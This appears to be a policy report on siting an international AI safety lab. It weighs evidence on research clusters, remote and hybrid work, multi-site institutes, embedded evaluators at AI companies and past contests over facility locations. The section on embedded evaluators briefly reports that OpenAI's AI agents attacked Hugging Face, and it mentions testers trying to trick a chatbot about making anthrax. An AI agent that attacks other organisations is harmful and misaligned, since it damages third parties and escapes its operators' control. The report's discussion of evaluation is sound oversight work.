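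Germany in the 1930s is an unusual setting. Scientists who stayed may have gained laboratory space or promotions when their colleagues were expelled, which could hide a real loss from their colleagues' absence. But long-distance collaboration, by letter and train, was much slower then. If physicists didn't need good colleagues nearby under those conditions, researchers with video calls and shared code probably don't need them more.

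Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* adds two qualifications. The quality of a professor's co-authors mattered a great deal, wherever they worked. The quality of the local department was also very important for PhD students, who did not yet have networks outside their university. A safety lab would probably include people like both groups, because it would need experienced leaders and would have to train many newcomers. On this evidence, the leaders could work from several cities, but the newcomers should work near them.

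Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang ran a similar test in *Superstar Extinction*, which studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. Those whose research was closer to the dead scientist's lost more, but those who had worked in the same place lost about as much as those far away.

All of these people had already worked with the star, so the study can't show how the relationships began. Many may have started in a shared laboratory or at a dinner. Proximity could therefore matter for meeting collaborators but not for continuing to work with them. That would fit Atkin and colleagues' results on chance meetings, and it suggests that a lab with several sites should bring people together often in their first years.

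A famous recruit may also help by bringing new people into the field. Moser, Voena and Waldinger, in *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, find that American patenting rose by 31% in the fields of chemists who had fled Nazi Germany. The increase came from new researchers entering those fields, while existing researchers did not become more productive. AI safety is short of people, so this effect may be worth more to the lab than a small gain in output per researcher. The effect depends on whom the lab recruits and how visible their work is, so a good director could achieve it in any of the six cities.

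### From patents to AI safety

Patents are a poor proxy for safety findings. Companies file them to gain exclusive rights, and sometimes to use in lawsuits. A safety lab would produce papers, tests and datasets, and some of its most useful results would show that a promising method fails. The studies of scientists are closer to this kind of work, though they cover older fields and people in university posts.

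*The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Across Time and Space* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat) followed 9,483 elite life scientists, some of whom moved to a new institution. When one left, researchers at the old location cited the scientist's articles almost as often as before, but citations involving patents declined. Being near the scientist therefore seems to matter little for the use of published science and more for the use of industrial knowledge.

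AI safety research draws on both published and unpublished knowledge. A lab in Singapore can read a paper on interpretability the day it appears. It will have more trouble learning why a company abandoned a training method, or which test results the company's staff privately distrust, because much of this is never published. The more the lab's research depends on unpublished knowledge, the more the patent studies apply to it and the stronger the case for the Bay Area or London. Formal agreements with the companies could provide some of this knowledge at any site, but the lab's staff would need to know what to ask for.

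A cluster also makes it easier for staff to leave. Moretti tracks inventors rather than employers, so his estimate still counts a gain when an inventor learns a great deal at one firm and uses it at another. The lab would benefit only while the person stayed. Suppose the lab loses six months of work each time it replaces a researcher. If competing offers led an extra 10% of staff to leave each year, the lab would lose 5% of its working time, which would cancel the predicted advantage of the Bay Area over Montreal. The public might lose less than the lab, because a researcher who leaves for a company's safety team may do equally useful work there.

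All the patents and scientific careers in these studies also predate AI systems that can do research. Leading AI companies now use their models for part of their research, and a safety lab would do the same. If models did half the lab's work equally well from any city, a 5% gain in the human staff's output would raise total output by only 2.5%. Access to computing and the best models would then matter more than the number of researchers nearby.

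That calculation assumes that human and machine work simply add together. If the models run experiments quickly but people still have to choose the questions and check the answers, human work limits the lab's output, and a 5% improvement in that work could raise the whole lab's output by 5%. Choosing questions may also be the part of research that benefits most from talking to others. Companies may give their own staff better research models than they offer outsiders, and most of the people who know how to get good work out of those models are near the companies' offices. Automation therefore weakens the case for joining a cluster if the lab has equal access to the models, but may strengthen it if the lab has to learn from its neighbours what the newest models can do.

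## Experiments and large-sample studies of remote and distributed teams

Studies of clusters compare cities, so they can't show what happens inside one organisation when colleagues work apart. Hybrid staff work some days at home and the rest in the same office as their colleagues, fully remote staff always work from home, and multi-site staff work in an office but have some colleagues in another. A single-campus lab can offer hybrid work and still keep its staff in one city, while a hub-and-spoke or distributed lab has to make multi-site or remote work succeed. No randomised trial seems to have compared single-site and multi-site research laboratories, so the evidence has to come from shorter tasks, other kinds of office work and publication records.

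### Randomised experiments

Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav, in *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* (2022), tested whether people come up with fewer ideas together on a video call than in the same room. According to Nature Asia, they recruited 1,490 people at five sites of a telecommunications infrastructure company in Europe, the Middle East and South Asia. They paired participants at random, some face to face and some on video, and asked each pair to think of product ideas and choose one to submit. The face-to-face pairs produced more ideas, and more creative ones. But the video pairs were no worse at choosing, and Scientific American reports that the ideas the two groups submitted did not differ in quality.

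Brucks and Levav also ran a laboratory version with more than 600 people. Eye tracking showed that people on video calls looked mostly at the screen, and The Loh Down on Science's *Zoning Out of Zoom* suggests that this narrow visual focus may narrow their thinking too. In the company trial, Brucks and Levav excluded the results from engineers in Poland, who met in a hotel conference room and ignored much of the procedure (Medical Xpress, 2022). Excluding a site after the trial can bias the result, but the laboratory version found an effect in the same direction.

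A research lab rarely needs two people to invent something in one sitting. Many of its ideas take months, and some come to people thinking alone. *The impact of teleworking on employee idea generation* gives reasons to expect that working away from the office helps with this, because people can avoid interruptions and choose when to concentrate. The experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a project's opening discussions are worth travelling for.

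The best trial of hybrid work lasted longer and took place in ordinary jobs. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) studied 1,612 engineers, marketers and finance staff at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. From August 2021 to January 2022, people with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others came in on all five days. Over those six months, 7.2% of the office group left the company, compared with 4.8% of the hybrid group, though the true reduction could be anything from almost zero to nearly five percentage points. Departures fell from 9.2% to 4.2% among women but hardly changed among managers.

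Bloom and colleagues found no difference in promotions or performance reviews over two years, including the scores for innovation, and no difference in how much code 653 computer engineers wrote. Two features of the experiment weaken this evidence. Trip.com extended hybrid work to everyone after the experiment, so both groups could work from home for most of the two years. The company also assigned people by birthday, so most teams must have had members in both groups. If absences on Wednesdays made a whole team slightly worse, both groups would be affected, and comparing them would not reveal the harm.

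The effect on departures could still be valuable. If a lab of 200 people kept an extra 2.4% of its staff every six months, it would have about ten fewer departures a year. If each departure meant six months of lost work, as in the earlier example, hybrid work would save the lab about 2.4% of its working time. That is roughly half the Bay Area's predicted advantage over Montreal in the cluster estimates. But a single-campus lab could get this benefit in any of the six cities. The result does not support having offices in several countries, because the hybrid staff at Trip.com still spent three days a week with their colleagues.

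A third experiment tested short in-person meetings between researchers, which a distributed lab could easily copy. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues used a grant programme for medical imaging at Harvard Medical School and its affiliated hospitals. Prospective applicants had to attend one of three evening events. The organisers randomly divided the 402 participants among twelve rooms, where each person spent 45 minutes beside a poster of their own idea and 45 minutes looking at other people's. Everyone later received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so the main difference between pairs of participants was whether they had been in the same room.

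Two people from the same room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together, but the chance rose only from 0.16% to 0.28%. With about 34 people in each room, that is less than one extra pair per room. The result is only marginally significant in some versions of the analysis. Still, Boudreau and colleagues estimate that the evening had about a third of the effect of working in the same hospital, which is a lot for 90 minutes. They measured applications, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new partners did good research.

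### Laboratories that moved and engineers who went home

Asbestos removal at the Jussieu science campus in Paris forced laboratories to change buildings in a way that was close to random. After France banned asbestos from public buildings, a separate public body cleared the campus in five waves from 1997 to 2014. Laboratories often moved at short notice and had little say in where they went. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) uses 39,527 publications to follow 383 pairs of laboratories that the moves brought into the same building and 248 pairs that the moves separated.

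Sharing a building made two laboratories 3.5 times as likely to publish together. The pairs showed no sign of getting closer before the move, so they are unlikely to have arranged to become neighbours. The rise took at least two years to appear. When the moves separated two laboratories, Catalini found no clear fall in their joint work. He concludes that proximity mainly helps people find collaborators, and that existing collaborators can carry on from further away. Clancy reaches the same conclusion in *What's New Under the Sun*, in a review of research on cities and innovation.

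However, Catalini also found that laboratories that had moved apart gradually came to cite different literature, and that their joint papers were less likely to be in the most-cited quarter. These laboratories were still on the same campus, where the average distance between two laboratories was 170 metres. Researchers who could walk over for lunch kept working together, but researchers in London and Singapore might not. The gain from sharing a building also shows that a single campus does not guarantee contact, so a lab spread across four buildings in one city could lose some of the benefit of being in one place.

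Catalini found that meeting had the clearest effect at Jussieu on laboratories that had used different keywords and cited different papers, while Boudreau found the strongest effect at Harvard among people in the same clinical area. The length of contact may explain the difference. Two specialists may spot a shared problem in ninety minutes, but an economist and a machine-learning engineer may need months in the same corridor. An AI safety lab would want partnerships both within and across fields.

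Travel can supply some of this contact. *How do travel costs shape collaboration* found that chemists in different places started more high-quality and novel projects together when travel between them became cheaper. The gain was largest for good scientists with weaker colleagues nearby. A lab with several sites could therefore get more from its travel budget by spending it on isolated staff instead of splitting it equally between offices.

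The closest evidence on training comes from *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2025), which followed software engineers at a large American company from 2019 to 2024, through the office closures of 2020 and the later orders to return. Teams that had sat together lost a lot of contact when the offices closed and regained it when the offices reopened. Teams that already worked in different places saw less change, so they serve as the comparison group. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that sitting near teammates increases the feedback engineers receive on their code by 18.3% and improves the code's quality. Most of the gain goes to younger and newer staff.

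Earlier work by Emanuel and colleagues looked at a shorter distance, between two buildings a few blocks apart on the company's main campus. In the 2023 version of the paper, engineers in the same building as all their teammates received 22% more online feedback than those with teammates further away, though anyone could have sent this written feedback from anywhere. People seem to ask more questions, and give fuller answers, when they know the other person from working nearby. However, senior engineers wrote less code while they were teaching. In their 2024 summary, *The Power of Proximity*, Emanuel and colleagues warn that working from home may raise output now but weaken skills later.

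Emanuel and colleagues also found that having one distant teammate reduced the feedback that teammates who sat together gave each other, probably because the whole team moves its discussions online to include the absent member. If so, a lab with two sites should avoid splitting teams between them. Ten teams with one remote member each could lose more feedback than if nine teams sat in one office and the tenth sat together at the other.

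Contact between teams may also suffer when a whole organisation goes remote. *Dynamic Silos* (Zuzul, Pahnke and colleagues, 2025) found that communication networks inside organisations became more modular during the pandemic, meaning that people kept more to their own groups, and that those groups became less stable. Other things besides remote work changed in those years, but the finding is a warning for a safety lab, where people who study the inside of models need to hear what those who test the models have noticed.

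### Twenty million papers

Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, looked for the effect of distance in about 20 million journal articles from 1960 to 2020 and four million patents from 1976 to 2020. They call a team on-site if all its members are in one city and remote if they are in two or more. To separate new departures from extensions of existing work, they use a disruption score:

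D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

Here n_i is the number of later papers that cite the article but none of its references, n_j is the number that cite both, and n_k is the number that cite only the references. If 40 later papers cite only the article, 10 cite both and 50 cite only the references, D is (40 − 10)/100, or 0.3. A score near 1 means later researchers have stopped citing the older work. The 1953 article on the structure of DNA scores 0.96. The 2001 article on the human genome was one of the most important of its time but scores −0.017, so a low score doesn't mean that a paper is minor.

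In the raw data, 28% of articles by teams in one city had a score above zero, against 22% when the members were more than 600 kilometres apart. Much of that gap comes from differences in field, period, team size and the people involved. After Lin and colleagues adjusted for these, the figures were 20.4% for on-site teams and 19.5% for remote ones. For patents, the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 1.7.

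The threshold for disruption is also low, given that the paper is about breakthroughs. An article counts as disruptive whenever n_i is larger than n_j, so an article with two citations of the first type and one of the second qualifies, as does the DNA article. Articles by distant teams also received more citations on average. A government could reasonably prefer a lab whose papers other people use more, even if slightly fewer of them open a new line of research.

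Lin and colleagues' evidence on who does what in a team is more useful for designing a lab. They used 89,575 author contribution statements from four journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, to identify 21,373 scientists who had published with both on-site and remote teams. They then compared each scientist's work in the two settings.

| Task | Share who took part, on-site team | Share who took part, remote team |
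|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% |
| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analysing data | 58% | 50% |
| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% |

When the team was remote, the same person was less likely to help form the idea but just as likely to run experiments. Lin and colleagues cite a 2022 study of Microsoft's staff by Yang and colleagues for the related view that people who go remote mostly coordinate technical work and develop established ideas. In Axios' *Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas* (2023), the sociologist Erin Leahey suggests that data analysis suits remote teams because they can divide it into separate pieces. The table only partly supports this, since the same person was also less likely to analyze data on a remote team, though the drop was smaller than for conceiving and writing.

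Junior researchers lost the most in remote teams. In on-site teams, two authors had about a 34% chance of conceiving the research together, even when one was cited far more than the other. In remote teams, the chance was 33% for equally cited authors and 23% when one had ten thousand times as many citations. A distant professor seems to give a newcomer a task, while one in the same city is more likely to let the newcomer help choose the project. Lin and colleagues note that the on-site pairs may include more students with their supervisors, which would explain some of the difference.

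Cause is hard to establish from records like these because scientists choose both their projects and their partners. A team may look for a distant specialist because it already knows what it wants done. Most remote teams in the data probably also span several institutions. Lin and colleagues cite Cummings and Kiesler's 2005 work on research across organisational boundaries to support the view that teams in one place are better at combining knowledge. Two universities that share a project have to reconcile budgets, contracts and claims to credit even if they are on the same street. A lab with offices in London and Montreal would avoid part of that work because it would have one director and one computing system.

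*Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), another study Frey co-wrote, examines remote collaboration and disruptive discovery over almost the same six decades but reaches a different conclusion about recent years. According to O'Connor's (2022) summary of the results, which cover more than ten million teams in eleven fields, remote collaboration led to fewer breakthroughs from the 1960s to the 2000s but to more in the past decade. Lin and colleagues report that remote teams are less disruptive in every period.

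The samples may explain some of this disagreement. Lin and colleagues covered all fields but left out every article with an author who had more than one affiliation, and such authors are probably common in the newest international teams. The timing of citations may also contribute. An article from 2018 had only a few years to be cited before either study appeared, so the disruption score is least reliable for the decade on which the studies disagree. A long reference list also makes it more likely that a later paper will cite one of the references, which lowers the score whether or not the idea was new.

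IFOW's *How remote collaboration impacts innovation* attributes the reversal to better remote-work technology. Frey, in the University of Oxford's *Long-distance collaboration makes scientific breakthroughs more likely*, compares it to the delay between the arrival of electricity and the gains from learning to use it. But CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, quotes Brucks as saying that video calls will probably keep hindering idea generation even as people get used to them, since the effect appeared among engineers at work as well as in the laboratory. Both could be right, because a long collaboration includes much more than brainstorming, and better tools may help enough with the rest to outweigh a loss at the start. Because the two largest studies conflict, it would be unwise to choose a single campus mainly to get more disruptive papers.

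### What a safety lab could do at a distance

Very little of this research is about machine learning. Lin and colleagues excluded conference papers and online preprints, where machine-learning researchers publish most of their work. Their results for science as a whole come largely from fields where somebody has to be near a microscope or a patient. Machine-learning researchers run their experiments on computers that may be in another country, and two people in different cities can look at the same code and output. Distance should therefore harm the technical part of a safety lab's work less than it harms work in chemistry.

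A second site could take on tasks that can be specified in writing without much loss, such as running an established test on a new model, repeating a published result or building a dataset to an agreed design. It is harder to decide what a test for deception should look for, or whether an odd result is a discovery or a bug. Discussions of these questions resemble the conceiving stage in Lin and colleagues' data, so the people having them should spend time in the same place, at least at the start of a project.

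Emanuel and colleagues' findings on training probably apply best to a safety lab, because the engineers they studied wrote and reviewed code, as most of the lab's technical staff would. AI coding tools can now give programmers some of the feedback they would get from colleagues, wherever they work, so distance may come to matter less for learning to program than for learning to choose a research question. The lab would still have good reason to seat newcomers beside experienced colleagues, as Waldinger's results for PhD students also suggested.

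The Trip.com result on departures should hold for machine-learning engineers, who do similar work and can easily find other jobs. It would not help staff who cannot work from home because they handle a company's unreleased model in a guarded building. The result also does not justify going fully remote. *Working from Home* found that people who worked mainly at home reported poorer health and more sleep problems than people who didn't work at home, while hybrid staff did not. This is only a correlation, and people in poor health may be more likely to choose home working.

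If the lab has several sites, the choice of cities affects how much contact their staff can have. In Lin and colleagues' raw figures, 24% of articles by remote teams within one time zone were disruptive, against 22% for teams in different time zones. Paris and Zurich keep the same hours and London is one hour behind, so staff in any two of them could talk throughout the working day and make short visits. San Francisco and Singapore share almost no working hours. Offices in those two cities would suit separate teams with separate projects, and their members would be unlikely to start joint work without first meeting in person. At Jussieu, even neighbours took at least two years to start working together, so a lab that plans to open a second site would do better to keep its founding staff together for the first few years.

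## The record of research institutions with several sites

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) worked from one main site in Reading, England, for about forty years before it opened two more. The histories of research institutions with several sites cover matters that experiments on remote work leave out, such as who pays for a second site and what happens when the money stops. But these histories probably make multi-site research look easier than it is, because institutions that have lasted are easy to find and keep good records, while many that failed left few traces.

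### Weather forecasting on three sites

ECMWF is an intergovernmental organisation with around 500 staff from more than 30 countries, according to the job board Academic Positions. Its member states control the budget through a council, and one director-general runs all three sites. Science Business' *European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* describes Reading as the headquarters, Bologna as the home of the data centre, and Bonn as the main location for work connected with the European Union.

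ECMWF needed a home for its next supercomputer, and in 2017 the member states accepted Italy's offer of a former tobacco factory in Bologna. ECMWF also runs the climate and atmosphere services of Copernicus, the EU's Earth-observation programme, and because of Brexit it moved that work to Bonn, on EU territory. It did not open either site to spread researchers around Europe.

ECMWF separates staff from chips, as Juijn and colleagues recommend. Its computers in Bologna handle about 900,000 jobs a day, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Many of the people who submit those jobs work in Reading or in the weather services of the member states, which can use a quarter of the capacity.

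The move to three sites took ECMWF about five years. In its *Annual Report 2018*, management called the first year of planning "a bit of a juggling exercise for all", because staff had to design the new data centre and a framework for working on several sites while keeping the forecasts up to standard. ECMWF became a multi-site organisation in 2021, according to its *Annual Report 2021* (2022). Its first full year on three sites was 2022, when it also moved its data archive from Reading to Bologna (*Annual Report 2022*). A new AI safety lab could open a second site faster because it would have no live service to move, but doing so would still take up the time of its few senior staff.

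The split doesn't seem to have damaged ECMWF's science. In 2025, ECMWF reported that an upgrade had improved one of its main measures of forecast skill more than any upgrade since 2011. It also put its first AI forecasting system into daily use that year. This is ECMWF's own account, and nobody can know what it would have achieved on one site. It is still investing in its original base, where construction of a new headquarters began in 2025.

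### Molecular biology on six sites

European governments founded the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) in 1974, with its headquarters in Heidelberg. It now has five other sites and chose some of them to be near equipment it could not bring to Heidelberg. The Hamburg site uses the powerful X-rays from a particle accelerator there, and the Grenoble site uses nearby X-ray and neutron sources. EMBL's bioinformatics institute is in Hinxton, near Cambridge, on the same campus as one of the world's largest genome-sequencing centres. The Rome and Barcelona sites each have their own research topic.

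An EMBL site can therefore do most of its research without waiting for Heidelberg, whereas ECMWF's forecasters depend on Bologna every day. All six EMBL sites still belong to one organisation, with one council of member states and one director-general. Most EMBL scientists have to leave after at most nine years. This rule lets EMBL change a site's topic without dismissing people, and the Rome site has moved from mouse biology to epigenetics and neurobiology. An AI safety lab with the same rule could drop a line of research that newer models had made irrelevant, but it would keep losing experienced people whom companies would be glad to hire.

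A site with its own sources of income can run short of money on its own. In the late 1990s, the Hinxton institute faced a funding crisis when European Commission grants ran out, even though biologists around the world used its databases. EMBL's member states could step in because the institute was part of their laboratory. A partner organisation with a separate budget would have had a weaker claim to their help.

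### Networks without a single employer

In 2017, Canada's federal government gave C$125 million to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, for a national AI strategy built around three institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. The government chose cities where leading researchers already worked, so none of them had to move. Yoshua Bengio was in Montreal, Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in Edmonton. Spreading the institutes across three provinces also gave each province a reason to support the plan.

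Each institute has its own board and raises some of its own money, while universities employ most of the professors. CIFAR pays for research chairs, but it can't move ten people from Edmonton to Montreal to work on an urgent problem. That may not matter much for basic research, but a safety lab would sometimes need to move people this way, for example when a company gave it two weeks to test a new model. The institutes also haven't stopped the net loss of researchers in Zeki's figures, although it might have been larger without them.

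ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, has even less central control. Machine-learning researchers proposed it in 2018, partly because many of their colleagues were leaving for North America. ELLIS approves "units" at existing universities and institutes, including some in Zurich and Paris. The host institutions pay for the units and employ their staff. ELLIS PhD students have supervisors in two countries and spend at least six months with the second supervisor. ELLIS can select good units, but it has little control over what they work on afterwards.

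A network like this is cheap and can start quickly because the researchers stay in their existing jobs. But ELLIS's supporters later founded institutes with their own buildings and staff, beginning in Tübingen in 2023, and CLAIRE's leaders now want a single research centre. Both European networks have moved towards concentrating their research, which suggests that loose membership did not give their supporters everything they wanted.

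### Sites that closed

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Irish government opened Media Lab Europe, a Dublin offshoot of MIT's Media Lab, in 2000. They expected companies to pay a growing share of the costs, but sponsorship was hard to find after the dot-com crash. The lab closed in 2005, when MIT and the government could not agree on a new way to fund it.

DeepMind opened its first research office outside Britain in Edmonton in 2017, to work with Sutton and his colleagues. It closed the office in early 2023, while its parent company, Alphabet, was cutting jobs. The office's small size and distance from headquarters probably made it an easy place to save money. Weak science is an unlikely explanation, because Edmonton had excellent researchers.

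Closing an office would be much harder for an intergovernmental lab than for a company, because the host state would have a vote. That would protect researchers who had moved their families, but it could also keep a weak office open for decades. The founding governments therefore need to choose sites more carefully than a company would.

### AI safety offices abroad

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, announced a San Francisco office in May 2024. City AM's *UK's AI Safety Institute set to open in San Francisco* put its London team at just over 30 at the time. AISI's *Announcing our San Francisco office* gave its aims as hiring more top talent, working closely with its American counterpart and engaging with the wider research community. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute to set up in San Francisco* reported that a research director would recruit and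 lead a technical team there, which would give newcomers a senior colleague on site.

It's hard to say how well the office met its first aim. The forum estimate of 50 technical staff at the institute in 2025 covers both cities, so it doesn't show how many people San Francisco brought in. The institute has recruited well in London. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that by May 2026 its staff included former employees of OpenAI and Google, though some of them may already have been working in London at Google DeepMind. Some of the institute's testing also doesn't require an office in California. The article describes four experts in a government building on Parliament Square trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax.

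The plan to work with the American institute was vulnerable to political change. In 2025, the US government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name. The lab should be ready to close any office that exists mainly to be near one partner when that partner's priorities change.

FAR.AI, a Berkeley non-profit that does technical safety research, opened its first office outside the United States in Singapore in July 2026. Before committing to an office, it tested partnerships there by working with Singapore's Cyber Security Agency on the security of AI agents and with a professor at the National University of Singapore. It is also working with the government agency that oversees digital technology and media to study how persuasive chatbots are. The office is too new to judge by its research, but it gives Singapore a technical safety employer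 of a kind missing from the 2025 forum list.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

EMBL has a site in Hamburg because its researchers use an accelerator there that can't be moved. For an AI safety lab, the nearest equivalent is an unreleased model and its training records, which a company keeps on its own systems.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. The promises came after OpenAI's own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on whether a company monitors all its uses of a model and how it responds to warnings,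 which evaluators cannot learn by sending questions to the model from another city.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work on these terms. The six-person team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The team can't see customer data or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the findings.

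OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four organisations. Its protocol, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, includes "a secure, on-site environment". Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Staff from Transluce, a non-profit research lab, are due to spend six weeks on site from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve each person and that their access is not comparable to an employee's.

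Many safety researchers consider these terms much weaker than the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four partners credible and the investigations valuable, but agrees that OpenAI has not met its commitment.

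These schemes are the best argument so far for some staff in the Bay Area, where both companies have their headquarters. Suppose the lab kept six people at each of three companies all year. If each person stayed four months, like Apollo's team, the lab would have to fill 54 postings a year, which is a lot of travel for a staff of 200 in Zurich or Singapore. It would be simpler to have 18 people who lived nearby and stayed for a year or two. This argument supports an office of 18, but it does little to justify putting the other 182 people in California.

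Even a lab close to an AI company would need the company's permission to work on site. METR is in Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco. Yet when two of its staff and a colleague from another non-profit investigated the July attack, OpenAI at first gave them two days on site. It later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The three had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A local team can accept a sudden invitation more easily than one that has to fly in, but the company's permission limited this investigation, not distance. The lab would need a contract that gives it access, and several governments acting together may be able to negotiate better terms than a small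 non-profit can.

Embedded staff might also be unable to share what they learn. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the unredacted version of its findings goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the lab accepted similar terms, its main office might learn little from its staff in San Francisco. The lab's agreements should therefore allow embedded staff to brief named colleagues at the main site, who would accept the same confidentiality duty.

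People who spend years in a company's offices may come to see its risks as the company does, or hope for a job there. Regular rotation back to the main site would reduce that danger and let them share their experience with new staff. But it would be expensive, and unpopular with staff whose partners had found work in California. A posting of about two years might be a fair compromise.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind could also give evaluators the same access in London as in California. A lab based in London could then embed people in the companies without opening a second office.

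### Dividing the work and opening a site

An access office in the Bay Area would follow ECMWF's model, since it would do work that the main site can't. But its staff might end up only running tests that other people had designed. Lin and colleagues found that scientists were less likely to help conceive the research when their team was remote, and a branch office could have the same problem. The office should therefore have a senior researcher who can start projects, as the British institute planned for San Francisco.

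A larger second site would do better with its own research topic, as at EMBL. One city might specialise in interpretability and another in tests for dangerous behaviour, so that each team could work in one place. The drawback is that the two groups would no longer meet at lunch. This separation matters less at EMBL than it would at a safety lab, because a structural biologist in Grenoble rarely needs last week's findings from Barcelona.

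Small offices are inefficient whatever they do, because support staff make up a larger share of them. If every office needs three people for management, security and administration, those three are 30% of an office of ten but 10% of an office of thirty. An office also needs at least two complete teams, so that newcomers have experienced colleagues nearby and the office still has a leader if one leaves. Two teams of six, as in the groups at Anthropic and OpenAI, plus three support staff give a minimum of about 15 people. No study has tested this number, but it is a reasonable starting point.

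For smaller groups, a grant is usually better than an office. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a mix of outside programmes and in-house teams. A programme director would choose a problem, award grants to universities or companies, and stop after a fixed period (five to seven years at agencies modelled on ARPA). In-house teams would do the sensitive work, such as cybersecurity research that could also help attackers. A safety lab could divide its work the same way. For example, five interpretability researchers in Montreal who didn't want to move could study openly available models on a five-year grant at Mila, while the lab's own staff tested unreleased ones.

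Outside programmes also need people to connect them with one another and with those who will use the results. The Centre for Future Generations would give this job to "systems engineers", and it reports that DARPA, formerly ARPA, spent 7 to 9% of its research budget on them in 2017. In a lab of 200 people, the same share of staff would be 14 to 18 posts. Grant holders could also ignore an emergency that the lab's own employees would have to work on.

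The rules for opening a site matter because every member state has a reason to want one. The partners in the Square Kilometre Array, a giant radio telescope, ended up dividing it between South Africa and Australia. To resist this pressure, the lab's founding agreement could let only the director propose new sites and have the member states vote on each proposal. The lab could also test these proposals the way ARIA, a British agency modelled on DARPA, tests its programmes. ARIA's programme directors spend three months developing a plan and defending it to the agency's leaders and independent experts before the programme can fully begin.

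The host should commit its share of the money for the whole first term, given what happened in Dublin and Hinxton, and should have no say over which researchers work at the site. The site should close at the end of the term unless the members vote to renew it, so that a government that wanted to keep a weak office would have to win a vote for renewal rather than just block a vote for closure.

A Bay Area access office is the only site that might be worth opening early, while the lab's main staff are still learning to work together. But the lab should sign its access agreements before it signs a lease. Otherwise, if the companies refused or offered desks in London, the lab would be paying San Francisco rents for an office with no special purpose.

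## The record of contests over where to put international facilities

Governments that build a research facility together usually settle its location by bargaining and give the losing bidders something in return. Compensating them is easier when the facility is a large machine, because other countries can make its parts or house some of its equipment. An AI safety lab would have much less to share out. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is a closer precedent, because it had to move about 900 office staff out of London after Britain voted to leave the European Union. EMA asked its staff beforehand which cities they would move to, so their answers can be compared with what happened.

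### Contests over machines

Geneva, Copenhagen, Paris and Arnhem competed for CERN, and Geneva won. It was central, it was in a neutral country, and it had long experience of hosting international organisations. Copenhagen had Niels Bohr, one of the most eminent physicists in Europe, and housed CERN's theory group until 1957. The theorists could work there because they didn't need an accelerator, but CERN still moved them to Geneva.

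Opponents of hosting CERN in Geneva forced a cantonal referendum, partly because they feared for Swiss neutrality, and lost it in June 1953 by about 16,500 votes to 7,300. The vote caused little delay because governments were still finishing the founding convention. In an informal history of CERN's origins, Konrad Seifert counts almost four and a half years from the first public proposal to full ratification, and choosing the city took only a few months of that. Supporters of a lab in Zurich should still allow for a local vote if the plan needs public land or money.

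The contest over ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, went much worse. The finalists were Cadarache in southern France and Rokkasho in northern Japan, both technically suitable. China and Russia supported the French site, while the United States and South Korea supported the Japanese one. That left the six partners split three against three, with no rule for breaking a tie.

Japan eventually gave up its bid to host ITER in return for a generous package. It would pay about a tenth of the construction cost but receive about a fifth of the staff posts and extra manufacturing contracts. It could also nominate the first director-general, and Europe would pay half the cost of a group of fusion projects in Japan. The EU had already made a similar bargain internally, in which Spain withdrew its site, Vandellòs, and Barcelona got the agency that manages Europe's contribution to ITER.

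Lund in Sweden, Bilbao in Spain and Debrecen in Hungary competed for the European Spallation Source, which will produce neutrons for studying materials. An expert review found that all three could host it, so the choice depended on money and diplomacy. Sweden and Denmark together offered to pay nearly half the construction cost, and most of the interested governments backed Lund. Copenhagen got the data centre, and Bilbao got work on parts of the accelerator.

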